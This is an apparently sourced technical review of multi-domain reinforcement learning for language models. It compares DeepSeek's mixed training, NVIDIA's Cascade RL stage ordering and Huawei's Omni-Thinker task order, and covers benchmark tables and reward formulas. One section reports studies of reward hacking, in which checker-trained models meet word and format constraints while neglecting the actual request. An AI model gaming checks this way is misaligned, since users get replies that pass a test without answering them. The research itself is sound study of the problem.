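DeepSeek tested how the language-consistency reward affects performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward kept language consistency stable, left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. Guo and colleagues accepted the lower coding performance because people find single-language reasoning easier to read. The effect on performance may have been different in DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is nearly a hundred times larger.

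Like the helpfulness score, this reward serves a human preference, but a program computes it. It is much harder to exploit, and DeepSeek used it in both rounds of reinforcement learning, not only at the end.

### No comparison run

The checkpoints come from before and after the whole final stage, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the last 400 steps alone. The Codeforces rating might have risen by 283 points during the 1,300 reasoning-only steps and then held steady, or it might equally have risen by 400 and lost some of that gain after preference rewards were added. A score at step 1,300 would show which happened, but the published results don't include one. Most of the chat gain probably came from the preference phase, since the earlier round of reasoning-only training added only about six points on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the Arena-Hard score.

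DeepSeek also did not publish full scores for a run that used preference rewards from the start or continued them past 400 steps. The results therefore show that a short, late preference phase can raise chat scores sharply without a visible net loss in maths or code, but not that late is better than early or that 400 steps is the right length. The safe length presumably depends on the reward model, because one with fewer errors would give the language model less to exploit.

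### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek later dropped the separate preference phase. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (September 2025) reports merging reasoning, human alignment and agent training into a single stage of reinforcement learning. Agent training teaches a model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. V3.2-Exp used the same post-training procedure and data as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, so that model had already been trained this way.

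*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the December report, keeps the merged stage and gives the same reason. Training in several stages often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while learning new ones. A single stage avoids this and balances performance across domains. A different risk had shaped DeepSeek-R1, that the model would exploit a reward model.

DeepSeek had also changed the reward for general tasks, replacing the reward model trained on pairs with a generative reward model, a language model that grades each response against criteria written for that prompt. This resembles the judge with checklists that Weng and colleagues tested. A more reliable reward may partly explain why DeepSeek could extend mixed training from 400 steps to thousands, although DeepSeek does not make that connection.

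The merged stage also had a different starting point. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for maths, programming, agent tasks and other domains, then trained the final model on their responses. After this supervised step the model was slightly weaker than the specialists, and mixed reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. The mixed training refined skills the model already had, which is easier than building them from scratch.

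*DeepSeek-V3.2* also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the scale of the judge's scores now affects how strongly general tasks influence training compared with maths.

DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale only on reasoning data during reinforcement learning, and it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also relaxed the variant's length penalty and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. Any advantage over the standard model could come from those changes, so the variant doesn't provide the missing single-domain comparison.

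In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the single mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation from its specialist models. It says distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that mixed reinforcement learning often causes. This fits poorly with its earlier claim that mixed training had closed the remaining gap between the model and its specialists. DeepSeek reports no side-by-side run to support either account.

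In V4, DeepSeek moved preference training into the training of the specialists, where the model itself acts as the generative reward model and learns to judge responses through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of that model's post-training gains to better data and practice environments, and none to a new algorithm.

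## Nemotron-Cascade: preference training first, checkable tasks after

DeepSeek left preference rewards until the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training, because the model could learn to exploit them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025), from NVIDIA, describes a method called Cascade RL that begins with preference training and then moves through checkable tasks one domain at a time. Its five stages of reinforcement learning are RLHF, instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order.

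The team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on millions of sample responses, many of them from DeepSeek's models. It then trained three models with Cascade RL. Two are "thinking" models, which always reason at length before answering. The third is a "unified" 8-billion-parameter model that can also answer immediately. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter thinking model unless another is named.

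### Why NVIDIA separated the domains

The case for separate stages is largely about engineering. In a mixed batch, an update may have to wait for the longest response and the slowest check. Checking a maths answer is almost instant, but running unit tests takes much longer. Checking a batch of 128 coding problems with eight attempts each took 1,172 seconds. Nemotron-Cascade cut this to 416 seconds by computing rewards asynchronously, but that would still hold up an update that included maths problems.

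The domains also needed different settings, as the table shows for the 8-billion-parameter thinking model.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Longest response, in tokens | Sampling temperature | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 72-billion-parameter reward model | 12,000 | 0.6 | 800 |
| Instruction following | Checker and reward model | 8,000, then 16,000 | 0.6 | 850 |
| Maths | Answer checker | 24,000, then 32,000, then 40,000 | 1.0, then 0.8 | 500 |
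| Code | Unit tests | 44,000 | 1.2 | 64 |
| Software engineering | AI judge comparing the fix with a human one | 16,000 | 1.0 | 60 |

In maths training, the first token limit forces the model to shorten rambling solutions, and the later, higher limits give it room for harder problems. The final extension to 40,000 tokens raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from about 30% to 40%. For code, the team compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the unified model. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy but could make training unstable.

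The penalty for mixing languages also had to differ between maths and code. A maths solution that mixed languages earned −1, but the same penalty made the model worse at code, so Wang and colleagues used 0 there. They suggest an explanation. Suppose all eight attempts at a coding problem fail and one of them also mixes languages. If that one earns −1 and the rest earn 0, GRPO gives each of the other seven wrong programs a positive advantage of 0.38, so the model learns to write more programs like them. If all eight earn 0, the group has no effect.

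The software engineering stage is only loosely verifiable. Running each proposed fix in its own software environment would have been too slow, so a language model estimated whether it matched the human-written fix. The benchmark for this skill does run tests.

Mixed training is still possible despite these difficulties, since a developer could set different limits and temperatures for different prompts in the same batch. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a later compromise by NVIDIA, which trained on most checkable tasks together but gave software engineering a separate stage because those responses take much longer to generate.

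### Four reasons to expect little forgetting

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why Cascade RL should cause little forgetting, even though it trains on one domain at a time.

1. The model learns from its own responses. Old behaviour keeps appearing in them as long as it remains useful, whereas supervised training drops old examples unless a developer replays them.
2. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward instead of fitting an exact text. Knowledge that still helps to earn reward should therefore survive.
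3. The rewards mostly agree across domains. Cutting repetition and invented facts, for example, helps with chat, maths and code alike.
4. The developers kept the prompts in different stages as distinct as possible, and moved from general skills to specialised ones so that generic habits would not overwrite the specialised skills.

The first two have independent support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well. Like Huan and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning and moved the model's output probabilities less. How far those probabilities moved on the new task determined how much the model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting from supervised training, but in its toy model built on bell curves, supervised training could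 forget less if the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning was more robust when the distribution had several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model.

Those comparisons are between reinforcement learning and supervised training, but a developer choosing between sequential and mixed reinforcement learning needs a comparison of those two. The first reason also has a gap, because the model responds only to maths problems during the maths stage. It sees no chat prompts, just as in supervised training on maths, so no reward depends on whether its chat replies are still good. NVIDIA also removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

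Wang and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the third reason. Forgetting can still occur when two rewards conflict sharply, especially if the prompts are similar. This happened between the first two stages.

Other models trained in stages have forgotten more. Cai and colleagues found that training on a second domain typically lowered performance on the first, and that the first stage could also limit how much the model learned in the second. In one run described in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a model's maths score fell from 66.49 after its maths stage to 57.66 after later stages on question answering and then creative writing. NVIDIA put its open-ended training first instead, so its results may be due as much to the order of the stages as to any general resistance to forgetting.

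### Scores after each stage

Wang and colleagues tested every model after every stage. The table includes LiveCodeBench v6, which consists of programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from software projects.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
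| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

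The finished model scored higher than the fine-tuned one in every row of the table. The only large drop at any stage was on IFEval, where the score fell by 20.8 points after RLHF and then rose by 37.8 after instruction training. No score fell by more than 2.3 points in any single stage after that.

Arena-Hard is the main benchmark on which scores did not fully recover. The thinking model's score peaked at 89.9 after RLHF and ended at 85.8, with drops of 3.6 points during instruction training and 2.3 during maths training. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes after maths training to the choice of checkpoint and to chance, and a change of a point or two is unremarkable with 500 prompts. But Arena-Hard fell during maths training for all three models, by 2.3, 1.0 and 0.9 points, so the training may have caused a small real drop. The finished thinking model kept 14 of the 18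 points it had gained from RLHF.

The last two stages, code and software engineering, are a weak test of forgetting because they lasted only 64 and 60 steps. The maths stage lasted 500 steps, so it is better evidence. During that stage, the AIME 2025 score rose by 7.9 points, the IFEval score rose slightly and code scores improved.

Instruction training also interfered with reasoning, lowering the AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points and the LiveCodeBench v6 score by 1.4. Wang and colleagues found that this stage generally lowered the model's entropy and shortened its reasoning. They report that maths and code training at a high temperature brought entropy back to normal, and both scores ended well above their earlier levels. The unified and 14-billion-parameter models lost almost nothing on maths or code during instruction training.

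### Why preference training improved code

RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench v6 score by 10.6 points, although its prompts contained no maths or code. The code stage added only 2.9 points. RLHF also raised the AIME 2025 maths score by 3.5 points. Bhaskar and colleagues had seen small maths gains from preference training, but nothing close to the code gain here.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from RLHF to shorter, less repetitive responses. After fine-tuning, their small models often reasoned for too long, leaving 15% to 20% of AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. RLHF training lowered the limit to 12,000. The reward model normally scored only the final summary, as in DeepSeek-R1, but if the reasoning exceeded the limit, it scored the whole unfinished text, usually low. After RLHF, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench and was more accurate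 on easy, medium and hard problems.

Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish, and not from human preferences. A run with the same length limit and a different reward would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. They did, however, vary the size of the reward model in tests on another 7-billion-parameter model. The largest reward model gave an AIME 2025 score about three points higher than the smallest, while code scores differed by less than one point. These results suggest that the quality of the preference reward matters for maths, but give little sign that it matters for code.

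The transfer also depended on keeping maths out of the RLHF prompts. In early experiments, leaving maths prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. The team had expected the reward model to be less reliable than a checker on these prompts. This evidence is weak, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and two points is less than one problem. Still, excluding these prompts does little harm when a later stage can train on maths with exact rewards.

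### Two rewards that disagree about the same reply

The 20.8-point fall on IFEval came from a conflict between what people tend to prefer and what the user literally asked for. If a user asks for job interview advice in fewer than 60 words, a reward model may score a thorough 200-word reply higher than one that meets the limit, because people often prefer thorough advice. Wang and colleagues also note that the RLHF prompts were similar to those in IFEval, so habits the model learned during RLHF carried over to the benchmark.

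The drop is at the upper end of the 6 to 20 points that Bhaskar and colleagues saw in their preference-trained models, even though NVIDIA used a much larger reward model. The unified model lost 20.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 69.8 to 56.2. Scores on IFBench, which has different and harder constraints, did not fall for any of the three models, but they were low to begin with. DeepSeek-R1's final stage, by contrast, combined preference rewards with instruction-following data, and its IFEval score rose.

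A checker creates the opposite problem. If the prompt asks for a summary in under 300 words, a badly written 250-word summary gets the full reward. Wang and colleagues saw Arena-Hard scores fall in early experiments when a checker supplied the whole reward, though they give no figures.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this effect in Tülu 3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version with only a constraint checker. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop's prices, with instructions to include certain words, highlight at least six sections and write at least 972 words. The model repeatedly printed the required words in bold and never attempted the problem.

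Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in five model set-ups. After training with a checker, the models met the constraints in 45% of IFBench prompts on average, up from 27%, but an AI judge's average rating of how well they answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Part of that decline could come from constraints that make a good answer harder to write, but ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training. On those prompts, training moved the model away from higher-rated answers that also met the constraint.

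### A preference score for replies that pass

For the thinking models, NVIDIA combined the two rewards so that preference counts only after a response has satisfied its constraints. The reward model scores every response in the group, and the team normalises these scores in the same way as GRPO's advantages. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then squeezes each normalised score $\hat s_i$ into the range from 0 to 1:

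$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat s_i) & \text{if response } i \text{ passes}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A passing response always earns more than 1 and a failing one always earns 0, so no preference score can make up for a broken constraint. Here is the calculation for four responses with preference scores of 4, 2, 9 and 3, where only the third breaks the constraint. The last column shows the advantage after GRPO's usual normalisation.

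| Response | Passes | Preference score | Normalised score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | −0.19 | 1.45 | +0.72 |
| B | Yes | 2 | −0.93 | 1.28 | +0.43 |
| C | No | 9 | +1.67 | 0 | −1.72 |
| D | Yes | 3 | −0.56 | 1.36 | +0.57 |

Training pushes the model away from response C, which people might well like best, and towards the other three, most strongly towards A. If C had also passed, it would have had the highest reward and an advantage of +1.66.

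Response C fails, but the formula still includes its high score in the mean and standard deviation, which pushes the rewards of the passing responses closer together. The rewards of A and B differ by 0.17, but they would have differed by 0.55 if the normalisation had covered only the passing responses. A model that has just finished RLHF is likely to produce well-written replies that ignore the constraint, so the preference signal may be weakest when the stage begins.

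With this reward, the thinking model gained 37.8 points on IFEval and 18.2 on IFBench but lost 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 25.1 on IFEval and lost 2.9 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues don't give scores for the same stage with the checker alone, so it's unknown how much the combined reward helped.

Pyatkin and colleagues came closer to testing this with an earlier reward of the same kind. It added 1 to a passing reply's reward if the preference score was above 7, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. AlpacaEval 2 ended at 31.6, compared with 21.3 under the checker alone, so the preference score prevented most of the drop. IFEval still rose to 86.1, but IFBench reached only 30, compared with 44.6 under the checker alone. The two runs also differed in batch size and in the number of responses per prompt, so the preference score may not explain the whole difference. NVIDIA's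 large IFBench gain suggests that a combined reward need not limit IFBench this much.

The unified model avoided most of the damage without a combined reward. NVIDIA gave it RLHF in both modes, then instruction training only in the mode that answers immediately. IFEval rose from 50.1 to 90.4 in that mode, and the training carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3. Arena-Hard fell by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model trained with RLHF seldom writes poor replies when it answers immediately, so the checker has fewer of them to reward. However, they measured Arena-Hard only in thinking mode, which this stage did not train directly, so the loss in the other mode may have been larger.

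### How much the order matters

Wang and colleagues also tried instruction training before RLHF on the unified model and report much worse results, without giving scores. The stage tables suggest a reason. RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 20 points, while instruction training lowered the Arena-Hard score by only two to four. Running RLHF first should therefore let instruction training recover the IFEval loss with only a small drop on Arena-Hard.

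An early version of the pipeline trained on maths and code before RLHF. The team reversed the order after finding that a model already trained with RLHF started maths training with a higher score and needed far fewer steps. When instruction training happened mattered less for maths, since starting maths training straight after RLHF gave very similar results.

The best order also depends on the reward model. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved instruction-following training to the start, because RLHF with its new generative reward model barely affected instruction-following scores. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a stronger reward model of this type would reduce the conflict.

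### Sequential or mixed training at NVIDIA

Wang and colleagues argue that training on all domains together, as DeepSeek did for R1, leads to suboptimal performance. They don't report a run that mixes the domains using the same starting model, prompts and amount of training, so their results after each stage show that the sequence worked, but not that it worked better than mixed training.

The paper's closest comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which comes from the same base model. NVIDIA's unified model scored 80.1 on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-8B scored 67.3. But NVIDIA's model had already reached 72.8 after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, so much of that lead came from better fine-tuning examples. On LiveCodeBench v6, NVIDIA's model scored 56.7 after fine-tuning, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 58.3, and 71.1 after reinforcement learning. Cascade RL clearly improved its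 coding a lot, but a mixed run on the same data might have done so too.

Another NVIDIA team reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on many kinds of task at once was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the company's earlier staged approach. Its plot shows scores on many benchmarks rising steadily during a single mixed run. This is good evidence that mixing can work, but there is no matched sequential run to compare it with either.

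NVIDIA's main Nemotron models have since moved further towards mixing. *Nemotron 3 Super* still ran RLHF as a separate stage after the checkable tasks. By October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had merged RLHF and RLVR into one stage, where each response goes to the checker or reward model that suits its task.

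## Omni-Thinker: joint training compared with a planned task order

DeepSeek and NVIDIA each trained large models either jointly or in sequence, and neither published a matched run using the other method. Li and colleagues at Huawei tried both methods on a smaller scale in *OMNI-THINKER*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. One copy learned all four tasks together, while another learned them one at a time, in an order the team had worked out from single-task runs.

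### Four tasks and their rewards

Three of the tasks had checkers. Maths used answer matching and code used unit tests, as is usual. For question answering, the prompt listed several candidate answers, and the model had to write out the full text of the right one for a program to match. *Scaling Cross-Domain Generalization in LLMs via Multi-Task RL with Hybrid Rewards* (2025), the July version of the paper, compares this with training a model to pick a letter. On free-form questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the model that learned to write out answers scored about 51%, and the one that learned to pick a letter scored 41%.

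GPT-4.1 mini judged creative writing by comparing each response with a reference text, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The main rewards for all four tasks therefore ran from 0 to 1, which avoided the mismatch in units between checkers and reward models.

Every reinforcement learning run used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, a limit of 3,072 tokens per response and up to three passes through the data. Li and colleagues compared joint training and the planned order with four single-task models, and with a model made by merging the parameters of those four.

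### Results by domain

In the table, the maths score is an average over six benchmarks, and the code score is an average over two. The question-answering score comes from MMLU-Pro. The writing score is a win rate against GPT-4 on the writing and role-play questions of MT-Bench, where an AI judge picks the winner.

| Model | Maths | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.5 | 29.6 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
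| Trained on that task alone | 57.6 | 36.1 | 51.3 | 78.3 |
| Joint training | 54.8 | 32.1 | 48.8 | 83.0 |
| Planned order | 60.4 | 35.4 | 52.2 | 84.2 |

The jointly trained model scored below the single-task models by 2.8 points on maths, 4.0 on code and 2.5 on question answering. Its maths score was also slightly below the starting model's. But it beat the writing-only model by 4.7 points on writing. The joint pool had nearly twice as many maths prompts as writing prompts, so a shortage of maths practice is unlikely to explain the lower maths score.

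The planned order did better than joint training in every domain. It also beat the single-task models in all of them except code, where it scored 0.7 points lower.

The merged model scored higher than the joint one on code (34.4) and question answering (49.8), but its writing score of 67.5 was below the starting model's. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the writing score much further, to 44.2. The single-domain experiments showed a similar pattern, with the steepest losses after supervised training.

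Li and colleagues summarise these results as a gain for the planned order of 6.2% over joint training and 12.4% over merging. Both figures are relative. The four scores in the table average 54.7 for joint training and 58.1 for the planned order, a difference of 3.4 points, or 6.2% of 54.7. *Omni-Think*, an earlier workshop version, also describes its gain as average relative performance.

### How solid the maths and writing results are

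The finding that joint training made the model worse at maths depends on two small school contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In the July version of the paper, the joint model scored 19.3 on AIME and 64.0 on AMC, and its maths average was 58.2, above the starting model's 55.9. The revised version gives 11.3 and 51.0, and these two changes account for the average's whole drop to 54.8. AIME has 30 problems and the AMC set has 40, so the changes amount to two or three AIME problems and about five AMC problems.

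In the July version, the joint model improved on three of the four larger maths benchmarks and fell by 0.6 points on MATH-500. The planned order beat it on all four, scoring 81.0 against 77.6 on MATH-500 and 47.4 against 43.6 on OlympiadBench. The evidence that joint training helped maths less than the planned order did is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed maths. With the July maths averages, the planned order's overall gain over joint training would be 4.2% instead of 6.2%.

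The training settings also cast doubt on the comparison. The July version lists a penalty of 0.02 for drifting from the reference model in joint training but none for the planned order, which could have put joint training at a disadvantage. The revised paper lists no penalty for any run, yet the joint model's writing score is 83.0 in both versions, so it is unclear which settings produced it.

The writing result is based on even less data. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so each of the 20 writing and role-play questions is worth five points. The joint model leads the writing-only model by about that much.

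An AI judge also supplied both the training reward and the test score, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences, as with DeepSeek-R1 on Arena-Hard. This affects every model trained on writing, so it casts more doubt on their gains over the starting model than on the differences among them. Those differences could still arise because the joint and planned models learned the judge's preferences more thoroughly.

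### Choosing an order from single-task runs

Four tasks can be trained in 24 orders, and testing every order would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues instead trained the four single-task models and tested each one on all four tasks. They used the results to calculate backward transfer, a term from continual learning for the effect of later training on an earlier skill.

The printed definition of backward transfer repeats a task index, but the published matrix makes the intended quantity clear. It is the change in accuracy on one task after the starting model has trained only on another. These are the values in the July version, in percentage points:

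| Trained only on | Change in code | Change in maths | Change in questions | Change in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | – | −1.82 | −0.73 | −2.56 |
| Maths | +0.53 | – | −5.60 | 0.00 |
| Questions | +1.69 | −0.18 | – | −11.16 |
| Writing | +0.95 | +0.32 | +0.47 | – |
| Average | +1.06 | −0.56 | −1.95 | −4.57 |

The planned order follows from the bottom row. Training on other tasks harms code least, so code can safely come first. Maths comes second and questions third. Writing is harmed most, so it comes last, where no later stage can damage it.

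The revised paper adds a way to predict the final scores for any order. It rests on two assumptions. One is that training on a task always brings the model to the accuracy of the single-task model, whatever it learned before. The other is that each later task then multiplies that accuracy by a fixed ratio, which the single-task runs supply. If $S_i$ is the single-task accuracy on task $i$, $A_0(i)$ the starting model's accuracy and $A_j(i)$ the accuracy after training only on task $j$, then

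$$\text{predicted accuracy on } i = S_i \times \prod_{j \text{ trained after } i} \frac{A_j(i)}{A_0(i)}$$

For example, training only on questions raises question accuracy to 51.3 but lowers the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a new-to-old ratio of 0.85. Training only on writing raises the writing score to 78.3 and question accuracy from 41.5 to 42.0, a ratio of 1.01 for question accuracy.

- **Questions, then writing:** the model reaches 51.3 on questions, and the writing stage raises this to about 51.9. Writing finishes at 78.3.
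- **Writing, then questions:** the model reaches 78.3 on writing, and the question stage cuts this to about 66.5. Questions finish at 51.3.

Putting writing last is therefore worth about 12 points on writing and costs nothing on questions.

Li and colleagues ranked all 24 task orders by averaging the logarithm of each task's predicted improvement ratio. On the test benchmarks, the order code, maths, questions, writing came second with a score of 12.2, which corresponds to a typical predicted gain of about 13% per task. The top order had code and maths swapped and scored 12.9. The worst order was writing, questions, code, maths, which scored −2.1, so the finished model should be worse than the starting one.

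The July averages came from the same benchmarks that Li and colleagues used to report their results, so the planned order had a small unfair advantage. A separate ranking on validation data reduces this concern, because the planned order came second there too, just behind the order that ran code first, then writing, maths and questions.

### Predicted and measured scores

The July version also includes a run in the reverse order: writing, questions, maths, code. The table compares the measured scores for both orders with the revised paper's predictions.

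| Order | Maths | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, predicted | 57.3 | 35.4 | 51.9 | 78.4 |
| Planned, measured | 60.4 | 35.4 | 52.2 | 84.2 |
| Reversed, predicted | 55.5 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 62.1 |
| Reversed, measured | 58.2 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 75.0 |

For the planned order, the predictions were almost exact on code and question answering, and too low on maths and writing. For the reversed order, the predicted large loss on question answering did occur, but the measured score was 16 points lower than predicted. The writing score was 13 points higher than predicted.

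The model trained in the reverse order averaged 47.1 over the four tasks, compared with about 50 for the starting model, so a bad order can be worse than no further training. Joint training is safer for a developer who can't reliably pick a good order.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The ratios come from models that had never trained on the task in question. A skill the model has just learned may be easier to lose than one it has had since pretraining, or the next task may build on that new skill. The ratios can also differ between sets of runs. In the July version, maths-only training lowered question accuracy by 5.6 points, or about 13%, while the revised predictions imply a loss of 24%.

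### What writing does to entropy

Li and colleagues explain the prediction errors with entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives one token 97% probability and another 3% has an entropy of 0.13. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and an even split among four gives 1.39. Averaging the entropy over the tokens of many responses gives a single figure for a task.

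Entropy affects reinforcement learning because the model learns from differences among its own responses. Very low entropy may make the 16 responses to a prompt nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare, while very high entropy adds random errors to the responses.

Li and colleagues measured how each single-task run changed the entropy on all four tasks. Training on maths or code lowered it on every task, while training on writing raised it on every task. Cai and colleagues similarly found that entropy usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. A likely reason is that a checker accepts only certain answers, so the model concentrates its probability on the tokens that lead to them, whereas a judge can reward many different stories.

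This gave Li and colleagues a second reason to put writing last. The order that ranked first on the validation data put writing second, before maths and question answering. They rejected it because the writing stage would raise entropy, which the accuracy ratios don't measure, just before two tasks that need exact answers.

Omni-Thinker tested the idea by changing the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature directly spreads out the next-token probabilities. At a temperature of 1.2, accuracy on question answering fell from 51.4 to 13.9.

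It is less clear that writing training causes that much randomness. The writing-only model had higher entropy than the starting model but scored half a point higher on questions. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, including those where only one choice is correct, while training on stories may add variety mostly where several choices are acceptable.

The reversed run is also hard to explain by entropy alone. Its last two stages were maths and code, which should have lowered entropy again before the final test. If entropy caused the score of 22.6 on questions, it probably did so earlier, by making the question stage less effective. Maths training, which lowers question accuracy even by itself, may also have reduced the score. Scores after each stage of the reversed run would help separate these explanations.

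### The same order in other experiments

These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and later experiments give the planned order less support. In *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Omni-Thinker's order as a baseline on the same Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter version. They used about 20,000 prompts in maths, code, science questions and creative writing, and tested the models on seven benchmarks.

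| Model size | Joint training | Omni-Thinker order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 49.04 | 49.13 |
| 7 billion | 56.62 | 56.75 |

The planned order's advantage over joint training shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.1. On the larger model, the planned order scored lower than joint training on both maths benchmarks and on writing, and higher on one code benchmark and one science benchmark. The training data, the judge and the tests all differed from Huawei's original experiment, so this is not an exact replication. But if the benefit disappears when the data change, developers can't copy the order without measuring backward transfer again on their own data.

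Liang and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the order within each training step. Their method updates the model on one domain at a time, in a new random order at every step, so each domain's gradient reflects the updates just made for the others. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.59 with the random order and 58.48 with a fixed one. The model trains only briefly on each domain before switching, so it has less time to forget the others.

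*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* also uses Omni-Thinker's order, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In that run, the maths score fell by almost nine points during the later question and writing stages. In Huawei's single-task runs, training on questions had barely affected maths, and training on writing had slightly improved it. Backward transfer measured on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of backward transfer on another.

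Order does seem to matter among purely checkable tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes models trained on three reasoning domains in every possible order. Models that learned maths before science consistently did better than those that learned them in the reverse order, and the sequence science, maths, logic averaged only about 56%. This agrees with one part of Huawei's matrix, where maths training lowered question accuracy by 5.6 points but question training hardly affected maths.

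*One Step, One Lead* (2026) also found that joint training fell short of single-task training. Its Qwen3-4B model, trained jointly on four domains, was clearly behind the single-domain models on maths, instruction following and chat, and slightly behind on code. The chat result contrasts with Huawei's open-ended task, on which the joint model did better than the single-task model.

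## Meta's gradient study: equal sampling, unequal influence

A batch with equal numbers of maths and chat prompts may not give the two tasks equal influence on the model. Suppose a batch contains 64 of each, and the model writes eight responses to every prompt. If each attempt at a maths problem has a 90% chance of being correct, all eight will be correct on about 43% of the problems (0.9⁸). When all eight responses to a prompt get the same score, they contribute nothing to the GRPO update. That leaves about 36 maths prompts that affect training, compared with nearly all 64 chat prompts, because chat scores almost never tie.

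Differences in response length can reverse this imbalance. Suppose maths responses are four times as long as chat responses, and the developer averages the loss over all the tokens in the batch. The 36 maths groups then contain as many tokens as 144 chat groups would, or about 69% of the tokens that carry any training signal. Normalising the loss within each group, as Cai and colleagues did, gives every remaining group the same weight, so the maths share drops to 36%.

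### The effective mixture ratio

The effective mixture ratio is the share of the training signal that each task really supplies. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, give a formula for the part that depends on discarded groups. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on English and eight Indian languages, and dropped every group whose responses all earned the same reward. For a task $e$,

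$$s_{\text{effective},e} \;\propto\; s_{\text{nominal},e}\; p_{\text{mixed},e}$$

where $s_{\text{nominal},e}$ is the task's planned share and $p_{\text{mixed},e}$ is the fraction of its groups with more than one reward value. If a checker gives 0 or 1 and the model solves each problem with probability $q$, then $p_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$ for eight attempts. The table applies this to the batch of 64 maths and 64 chat prompts.

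| Chance of solving each maths problem | Maths groups left | Effective maths share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 7% |
| 10% | 36 | 36% |
| 50% | 63 or 64 | 50% |
| 90% | 36 | 36% |
| 99% | 5 | 7% |

As the model improves, the maths share rises and then falls, while the planned share stays at 50%. The table assumes that all problems are equally hard. With a mix of easy and hard problems, more groups drop out. If the model always solved 90% of the problems and never solved the rest, its average would still be 90%, but every maths group would drop out.

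Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the effective ratio of their runs because they hadn't logged which groups were discarded. Developers who want to know this ratio have to record it during training.

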